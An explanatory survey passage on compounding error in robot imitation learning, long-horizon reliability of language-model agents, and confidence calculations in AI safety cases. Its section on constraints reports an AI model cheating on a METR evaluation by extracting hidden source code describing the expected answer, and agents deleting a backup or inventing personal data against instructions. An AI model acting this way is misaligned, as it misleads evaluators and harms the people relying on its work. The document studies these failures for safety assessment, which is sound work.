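The damping recursion remains correct, but its L has to describe the system with the copy in control. Tests showing that the system is stable by itself and under the expert don't establish that it is stable under the copy. If developers knew the system's dynamics, they could check the system and copy together and reject any copy that made the system unstable.

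The problem is worse when a system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow as 2ᴴ for any learner that learns only from the expert's runs, even if its policy is random, changes abruptly or uses memory. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in about ten steps. The proof requires the state to have enough dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of H.

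### Testing policies on the hard example

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system from their proof, comparing plain behaviour cloning with diffusion policies. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually refining random noise, so it can choose among quite different actions in the same state. They ran one version that chose a new action at every step, and others that used action chunking, committing to 4 or 8 actions at a time without observing the state in between.

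Plain cloning's error grew sharply over the run. The diffusion policy that acted one step at a time did better, and chunking improved it further, with no sign of exponential growth. But purely random actions did better than all the learned policies. Their errors were larger at first, but the system damped them before they could accumulate.

During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in use rose. A developer who watched only the held-out error would have kept training and made the policy worse. The system was designed to be hard, so the results don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

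### Policies that escape the lower bound

A simpler system shows why less smooth policies can help. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the copy doesn't know which. It can add or subtract 1.1 times the deviation. The right choice brings the deviation to zero, and the wrong one multiplies its size by 2.2. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several strategies:

- The copy can alternate between adding and subtracting, so that it makes the right choice by the second step.
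- It can choose at random each time. A deviation of 0.001 then exceeds 1 only after nine wrong choices in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 512.
- It can let the choice depend on the size of the deviation, switching abruptly between size ranges. The deviation then grows at most 4.84-fold before it disappears.
- If the copy has a memory, it can work out the sign from how the system responded to its last action.

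These are illustrations rather than practical designs. Anyone using the random strategy in a safety argument would also need to be careful, because it keeps the average error low by concentrating the damage in a few bad runs.

Chunking is more practical. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove that if a system is stable without control, long enough chunks keep the total squared error within a constant factor of the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. During a chunk, the copy can't react to a deviation and make it worse, so the system has time to damp it. If deviations shrink by 10% per step and the copy's reaction at the start of each chunk can multiply them by 5, chunks of 16 steps are long enough, because 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.93, which is below 1.

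The copy gets this protection only if it carries out the whole chunk, not if it predicts 16 actions and replans after the first. The proof also assumes that each chunk is what a stabilising policy would do in some stable model of the system, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure this in training. If the system is unstable, chunking gives errors more time to grow. Chunking performed very badly in their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

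### Demonstrations that cover more states

For unstable systems, better demonstrations can supply information the learner lacks. In the pair of systems above, nudging x₁ to 0.1 during a single demonstration would distinguish the two, because A's expert would respond with −0.12 and B's with +0.095. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert stabilises the system, plain cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth in error, with a bound that grows only in proportion to H.

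Zhang and colleagues create this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions during execution. The recordings keep the expert's intended actions, so the copy learns how the expert recovers from disturbances without learning the disturbances. When the training data are half noisy and half clean runs, the copy's squared error in use is at most of order H times its error on those data. This bound requires the expert to stabilise the system, and both the system and the policies to be smooth.

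Both the noisy and the noise-free runs matter. Noise makes the expert drift from its usual path, and a copy trained only on noisy runs may never learn that path precisely. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions instead of the ones the expert intended failed badly. Training on the intended actions, with enough noise, worked about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert for several rounds.

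Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection and never puts an imperfect copy in control. But it requires someone to disturb a working system on purpose. That is easy in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues note that it may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and it would be hard to justify in a chemical plant.

### Does chunking help real robots for this reason?

Nearly all recent robot policies use action chunking, and many developers attribute its success to reduced compounding error. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation. Human demonstrators act partly from memory, but most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. This is a form of misspecification, because a policy without memory can't represent an expert who uses it.

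Suppose a demonstrator always waits ten steps after gripping a drawer handle and then pulls. The camera shows the same image throughout, so a policy without memory is trained on ten examples of waiting and one of pulling, and it pulls with probability 1/11 at each step. In 9% of runs it pulls at once, perhaps before the grip is firm, and in 6% it is still waiting after 30 steps. A policy that commits to a long chunk of actions can reproduce the pause.

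Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg onto a table and inserting a gear. Each policy took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions, and carried out a chunk of 1 to 15 of them before replanning. With human demonstrations, chunks of intermediate length worked best. When the demonstrations came from programs that used no memory beyond the policy's input, replanning at every step was best or nearly so, and success generally fell as chunks got longer. In the table task, adding pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the program's behaviour restored the advantage of longer chunks.

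Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly in the table task. If compounding error were the main reason for using chunks, this should have made short chunks much more competitive. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless program did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that compounding error mattered. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best length only slightly. Three rounds of corrections with a variant of DAgger made little difference for the memoryless program and no noticeable difference for the one with memory. They conclude that compounding error plays a part, but the demonstrator's use of memory has a much stronger influence.

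Giving the policy a longer memory supports this conclusion. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, policies that saw eight frames did best when they replanned often:

| Task | Frames seen | Success, replanning every 2 actions | Success, replanning every 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 80% |
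| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rates are uncertain. For the 90% result, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. But the pattern is the same in both tasks and matches the simulations.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives compounding error a larger role but explains the benefit of chunking differently. It compares chunking with "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it can't benefit from a shorter chain of decisions.

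On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. Shortening the chain was evidently unnecessary there. The demonstrators' use of memory didn't fully explain the gains either. The study measured how much the demonstrators' actions depended on the past by how much better a delayed policy could predict them, and this measure had little correlation with the benefit of chunking.

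Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations help because they contain less accumulated error. Under their assumptions about how quickly deviations can grow, the error of a single-step copy can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps. If the copy acts on observations up to k steps old, and predicts the expert's actions from them equally well, its error bound is of order (k + 1)^(H/k), whether it uses chunks or delays. For H = 20 and k = 10, that is a factor of 121 instead of about a million.

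Delays explain only part of the advantage of chunked policies over single-step ones. On Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, single-step policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and chunked policies 75.2%. Choosing the delay at random for each action raised success to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different past observations.

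The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error mattered most when they had few demonstrations. A safety argument therefore shouldn't apply an explanation of chunking from a small dataset to a large one without rechecking it.

The stability that Zhang and colleagues assume also needs checking. They expect it to hold for robot arms whose low-level controllers steer towards a commanded position, and they report large gains from chunking on Tool Hang. Goyal measured how deviations spread in the same task. Over 24 steps of the human demonstrations, deviations clearly shrank when they started at 1.4% of the tested states and clearly grew when they started at 31.3%. The rest were unresolved. Across all twelve tasks, the share of states where deviations clearly shrank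 over that period never exceeded 5.5%. A developer who claims that chunking lets a robot's errors die away needs measurements like these for the robot's own task. A higher success rate isn't enough, because chunking can also raise it by helping the policy reproduce a demonstrator's pauses.

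## How the success of language-model agents falls with task length

A language-model agent works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and reading the result. The simplest estimate of its reliability comes from the product rule. Suppose each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't correct a mistake. It then completes a task of H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to ½ gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

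H = ln(½)/ln(p).

If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. A higher chance of success requires a much shorter task. With p = 0.999, the task can have only about 10 steps if the agent has to succeed 99% of the time.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this model to single tokens on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models generate text one token at a time. If every token has the same chance of making the answer irretrievably wrong, long answers will almost always be wrong. With a chance of 0.001 per token, only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers would be right.

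The formula doesn't determine how small that chance can become, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that when p is already high, a small improvement greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the half-success length to 138 steps.

Another reply is that agents can correct their mistakes. An agent can run the program it has written, read the error message and fix the bug. If p is 0.99 and the agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the half-success length rises from 69 steps to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

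How many mistakes an agent can repair depends on the feedback it gets. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. It is therefore more plausible that an agent repairs nine in ten bugs that crash a program than nine in ten false assumptions that cause no visible error.

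### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made a mistake would not have reached half until turn 69.

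Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total can't explain the decline.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Length alone barely affected models with over 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, but self-conditioning still lowered their accuracy.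 Both effects make success fall faster than pᴴ, where p is the accuracy of the first step.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the text. The history also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns helped models without thinking, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

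A separate test measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn with a success rate of at least 80%. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Correct steps can have the opposite effect. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to predict eight steps of a puzzle at a time and found that it remained highly accurate if its first step was right. Errors then cluster in some runs. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes flawless runs more common than pᴴ predicts, but the runs that do have errors contain more of them.

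### Time horizons and half-lives

Most real tasks have no natural count of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

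Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard could explain METR's data. Under a constant hazard, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its time horizon then works like a half-life, with a success rate of 50% on tasks as long as the horizon, 25% on tasks twice as long and 12.5% on tasks three times as long.

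*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well without assuming a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a measure of difficulty, much like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with a time horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t).

Ord has since changed his view. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that the hazard probably falls during a task. The evidence comes from fitting a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is

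2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall if κ is less than 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

For an agent with a time horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.7) | Difficulty rating |
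|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 7 minutes |

An agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but worse on short ones. A safety argument usually needs the high success rates in the bottom row, where the curves differ by a factor of six. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

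### Time-horizon figures up to late 2026

METR's measurements rose quickly until early 2026. The figures below come from METR and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so comparisons between earlier and later figures are approximate.

| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
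| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR has few very long tasks, and the model solved most of the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore have no precise time horizon on this scale.

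The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the time horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

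Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on about 95% of the 2-minute tasks but only half of the 30-minute ones.

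Time horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons that forecasters infer from other benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which much everyday work lacks.

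### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The average hazard can fall over time even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half have a 10% risk. On average, 5.5% of attempts fail in the first minute. After an hour, nearly all attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so those still running are almost all on the easier tasks and fail at about 1% per minute.

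In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. A GPT-5 agent made six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. This variation in difficulty makes overall success fall more slowly with length than pᴴ calculated with the average p.

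Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help show which of these is happening. If the hazard is constant, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites estimates from METR's data in which it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Making a task 2.35 times as long therefore seems to quadruple the accumulated risk, which would mean that the risk per minute rises during the task.

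That conclusion assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task carries the same risk as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind with chains of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. The first half of each 48-step chain was identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were followed by 24 more.

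The second half of the long chain went much worse than the first. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right, whereas squaring the 87% success rate on the short task would predict 76%. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half of it on the second. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so leading agents may not show a drop of the same size. But these results show that an error rate measured on short tasks can greatly understate the error rate for the same steps in a longer task.

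### Hard steps and sudden failures

Developers can shorten the context by splitting a task into separate calls to the model. Pushkin and Abbé tested this on two puzzles, giving the models the winning strategy in advance. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, and in Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two equal blocks of coloured pieces. The models generally did better when they received only the current position and had to produce one move per call than when they had to produce the whole solution at once.

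A separate call for each move also prevents recovery, because later calls cannot detect an earlier mistake. This did little harm in Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare and spread over many moves. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time, so a run could look flawless until it failed at one of them.

The average error rate doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly across the moves or concentrated in one. Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces in each block takes 195 moves. Suppose the average error rate is 0.3% per move. If every move carries the same risk, the success rate is 56%, and taking the majority of three independent answers for each move raises it to over 99%. If a single move carries all the risk, that move fails 58.5% of the time, so the success rate is about 42%. Voting then lowers it to about 37% if the wrong answers all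 agree.

Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever several answers disagree, and combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions. Predicting further ahead can reveal that a move leads to trouble. With 13 pieces in each block, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when each call produced one move, with or without voting, but it succeeded in 76% of runs with the new method. Different models mostly had trouble with different moves, so combining models might also help.

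Agents that use real software fail for more varied reasons. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way and used a language model to classify the failures. As the tasks grew longer, errors in planning and memory became the main causes of failure. An agent that adopts a bad plan may carry out every later step correctly and still fail, which a model that assumes independent errors at each step doesn't capture.

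### Whether early constraints still hold late in a run

A safety constraint given at the start of a run, such as "never delete the backup", has to hold at every later step. An agent with an independent 0.0001 chance of breaking it at each step will break it at least once in about 10% of 1,000-step runs.

Recovering from mistakes helps agents complete tasks more than it helps them keep constraints. An agent that deletes a backup may notice the mistake and finish the job another way, but the backup is still gone. Longer time horizons that come from better recovery therefore don't imply that agents have improved as much at keeping constraints.

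Memory failures, including forgotten constraints, made up a larger share of failures in Wang and colleagues' longer tasks. Agents in their examples also broke rules for other reasons. One deleted a backup before a data transfer was complete because it had planned the steps in the wrong order. Another filled in a contact form with an invented name despite an instruction not to make up personal information. The growing share of memory failures doesn't establish how the failure rate per step changes over a long run, and direct measurements of that change seem to be scarce.

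A score for completed tasks may not show that the agent broke rules. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A model can exploit a loophole while the rule against it is still in its context, so the cheating wasn't necessarily due to forgetting.

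Zhao's results are a reason not to rely on short tests of a constraint, because the same step can be harder in a longer task. Developers could test this by presenting the same tempting choice at the same step in a short run and a long one. Through self-conditioning, one violation in the history might also make another more likely. This is only a conjecture, because Sinha and colleagues measured arithmetic mistakes, not broken rules.

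The software around the model matters too. Chen and colleagues note that it may summarise or discard earlier steps to fit a long task into a short context. If the summary omits a constraint, the model can't follow it, however reliable it is otherwise. Developers can repeat the constraint in every prompt, or enforce it outside the model, for example by giving the agent an account that can't delete backups. Enforcement outside the model doesn't weaken as the run gets longer, but it works only for rules that software can check, so following an instruction not to mislead a customer still depends on the model.

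## Combining doubts in a safety case

A developer who wants to deploy an AI agent has to combine many findings into one argument that the agent is safe enough. The argument may claim that the agent can't delete backups, that it rarely misleads customers, and that staff would notice if it did. An assessor can be fairly sure of each claim and still be unsure of the conclusion.

Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim, and doubt is one minus that probability. Both describe a belief about the system. An assessor who is 95% confident that a program contains no dangerous fault thinks there is a 5% chance that it contains one, which is different from predicting that it will fail 5% of the time.

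### Claims, side conditions and evidence

Barrett and colleagues assessed their cyberattack case with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes such a case as roughly tree-shaped, with the top claim above its subclaims and evidence, such as test results, at the bottom. An argument step connects each claim to the subclaims below it.

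Most steps also have a side condition, which states what must hold for the subclaims to establish the parent claim. Suppose a step argues that a system is safe because it is safe against each of five hazards. The side condition is that there are no other hazards and that the developers have considered these five in combination. If the side condition and the subclaims are all true, the parent claim must be true. If they only make it likely, the argument is incomplete.

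Evidence needs side conditions too. In Barrett and colleagues' safety case, a successful test of an emergency procedure supports the claim that the developer can take the AI system offline within a day. The side condition is that the test resembled a real emergency. A critic could object that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. Assurance 2.0 calls such a specific objection a defeater. Assessors put numbers on the remaining doubt only after they have resolved the defeaters, or accepted them as minor, and checked the logic.

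### The sum of doubts and the product method

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks how doubt about the premises of a valid argument should limit belief in its conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams had answered that the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises.

The proof is short. In a valid argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. So if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, and the union bound limits the probability of that. For premises with doubts d₁ to dₙ, therefore,

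doubt in the conclusion ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The product method instead multiplies the confidences in the premises, which assumes that the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses the product for deductive steps and offers the sum of doubts for steps that are not deductive. But Adams's proof doesn't cover a step whose conclusion can be false when all its premises are true. For such a step, the assessor has to add the doubt about the step itself to the sum.

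The sum of the doubts is exact when they are mutually exclusive and slightly too high when they are independent. For example, two independent doubts of 10% combine to 19%, not 20%. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that the sum is exact for independent doubts. They also list independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts bound, but the bound holds however the doubts are related.

Multiplying the confidence in each step can give a result that is too optimistic or too pessimistic. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, an assessor can be 99% confident that any given ticket will lose. Multiplying these confidences gives 37% confidence that every ticket will lose, even though one ticket must win. Adding the doubts gives the correct doubt of 100%, because no two tickets can both win.

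### A seven-day deadline with seven sources of doubt

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to one part of their case, the claim that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the AI system offline would take at most seven days. This claim has three subclaims. The table shows the illustrative confidence values. The values for the side conditions were calculated backwards from the results for the subclaims.

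| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Side condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The system goes offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component is the side condition that the three activities follow one another without delay. Even without it, the six doubts in the table add up to 1.3. Since doubt can't exceed 1, the sum guarantees only that confidence is at least 0. These numbers are compatible with certain failure, but they don't imply that the developer will miss the deadline. Multiplying the confidences in the three subclaims gives 0.22, and Barrett and colleagues report 0.2 for the whole fragment.

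They also calculated how confident an assessor would have to be in each component to reach 95% confidence overall. If all seven components have equal doubts, the sum of doubts allows a doubt of 0.05/7 in each, or 99.29% confidence. The product method requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. The methods nearly agree because the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues think that assessors could rarely justify 99.3% for claims about future attacks or how staff would behave in an emergency. This fragment is also a small part of the case, and with 200 components, each would need 99.975% by the sum of doubts.

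The subclaims also affect one another. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reworked the example and concluded that the product is nevertheless the right calculation. The probability that three things all happen is always

P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given detection and revision).

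The second and third subclaims are worded to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. If the assessor estimated their probabilities on that assumption, the three probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence. For example, successful detection might suggest a capable team, and the estimate for revision should already reflect this. If the assessor instead judged each subclaim in isolation, the product of 0.22 is only an approximation. Given confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.48.

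### Should a more detailed case score lower?

Both methods lower the score whenever an author adds a premise that is at all uncertain. Barrett and colleagues note that a case with more claims will therefore tend to score lower, even if it has more claims because it is more thorough.

Suppose a safety case contains the premise "staff will shut the system down in time", and an assessor gives it 90%. A more careful author replaces it with three premises: the alarm will reach the staff, they will have the authority to act, and the shutdown command will work. If the assessor gives each of these 90%, multiplying them gives 73%, although nothing about the system has changed. A consistent assessor would give each about 96.5%, which keeps the product at 90%. But people who habitually express "fairly sure" as 90% will rate the same case lower when it spells out more steps.

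Bloomfield and Rushby observe that removing any branch of the argument tree raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. But they argue that unless the branch was redundant, the remaining subclaims no longer guarantee the parent claim, so the author has to repair the argument. The missing doubt should then reappear, probably in a side condition. If the assessor doesn't notice the gap, however, an author who conceals a weakness gets a higher score than one who discloses it.

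More steps can also justify higher confidence. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers of more critical software to write detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code, but lets developers of less critical software skip that layer. The extra layer adds premises, but it replaces one large inference with two smaller ones that are easier to check. In earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, an assessor could raise the calculated confidence by hand to reflect this. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce.

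### Calculations that follow the argument

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note withdrawing their recommendation of both methods for general use. In their December report, they explain that the results are highly conservative and get lower towards the top of the tree. The results also depend very little on the argument itself. With the product method, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidences at the bottom of the tree, however the author arranges the steps between.

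Their replacement asks why a claim has several subclaims. All of them may be necessary, or each may cover different circumstances, or each may independently support the whole claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with three subclaims that have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
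| All are necessary and independent | product | 0.612 |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the last | product of 0.9 and the conditional values 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate 50%, 30% or 20% of the risk | weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | highest value | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | one minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

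The calculated doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule used, so choosing the wrong rule can matter far more than a small error in an input.

### Combining diverse evidence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of diverse evidence, developers want to show that a program has no unreachable code. Such code never runs in normal use, but a fault might activate it. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none. Static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

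The step has a side condition that the two kinds of evidence are adequately diverse and independent. If the assessor has 90% confidence in that, the method multiplies 99.5% by 0.9, which gives 89.5%.

This result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying by the side condition gives no credit at all to cases in which the condition is false. That makes sense if a failure of the condition would make both kinds of evidence worthless. If the methods merely overlap, testing still supports the claim, and a better estimate is

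0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

Assessors therefore need to write the side condition precisely, because "the evidence is sufficient" and "the evidence is independent" fail in different ways.

Independence alone doesn't justify multiplying the doubts, since the assessor may have been confident before seeing either result. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that high confidence after seeing evidence may mostly reflect high confidence beforehand. Suppose instead that the claim had even odds at first. Testing alone would raise the odds to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone would raise them to 9 to 1. If the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives combined odds of 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which is close to the 99.5% we get by multiplying the doubts.

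If the assessor started at 80%, the same two final confidences represent weaker evidence, and the combined confidence is 97.7%. If the assessor started at 90%, static analysis that leaves confidence at 90% has added nothing, and the combined confidence is 95%. Multiplying the doubts gives 99.5% in all three cases, because it can count the same initial confidence twice.

### Averaging over separate hazards

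For subclaims about separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. The confidences in the three subclaims are 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

Multiplying by 99% confidence that the three cases are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

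This calculation is valid when exactly one of the cases will occur and the weights are their probabilities. Suppose a drone will make one flight, in either calm weather, rain or snow. Its probability of landing safely is the average of its probabilities of landing safely in each kind of weather, weighted by how likely that weather is.

The weighted average isn't valid for the claim that the drone can cope with all three kinds of weather, because that claim is false if the drone can't cope with snow, however rare snow may be. With the confidences in the example, an assessor can be at most 80% confident that all three subclaims are true, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 65%. If the weights are shares of the risk, 90.5% is the share that the assessor expects the safety measures to cover, not the probability that the whole claim is true.

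The top claim in Barrett and colleagues' case needs the stricter calculation because the system has to be safe against both conventional and novel attacks. If an assessor gives these two subclaims probabilities of 95% and 90%, their equally weighted average is 92.5%, but the probability that both hold could be as low as 85%.

### Shared causes of failure

An argument that needs all its premises is stronger if they tend to fail together, but an argument that relies on backups is much weaker if a shared cause can make them fail together.

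In the example of unreachable code, suppose there is a 2% chance that testing and static analysis both used the wrong version of the program. Suppose also that the total doubts about the two methods are still 5% and 10%, and that all other failures are independent. The probability that both methods fail is then about 2.2% instead of 0.5%. More evidence from the same version of the program cannot reduce this probability below 2%.

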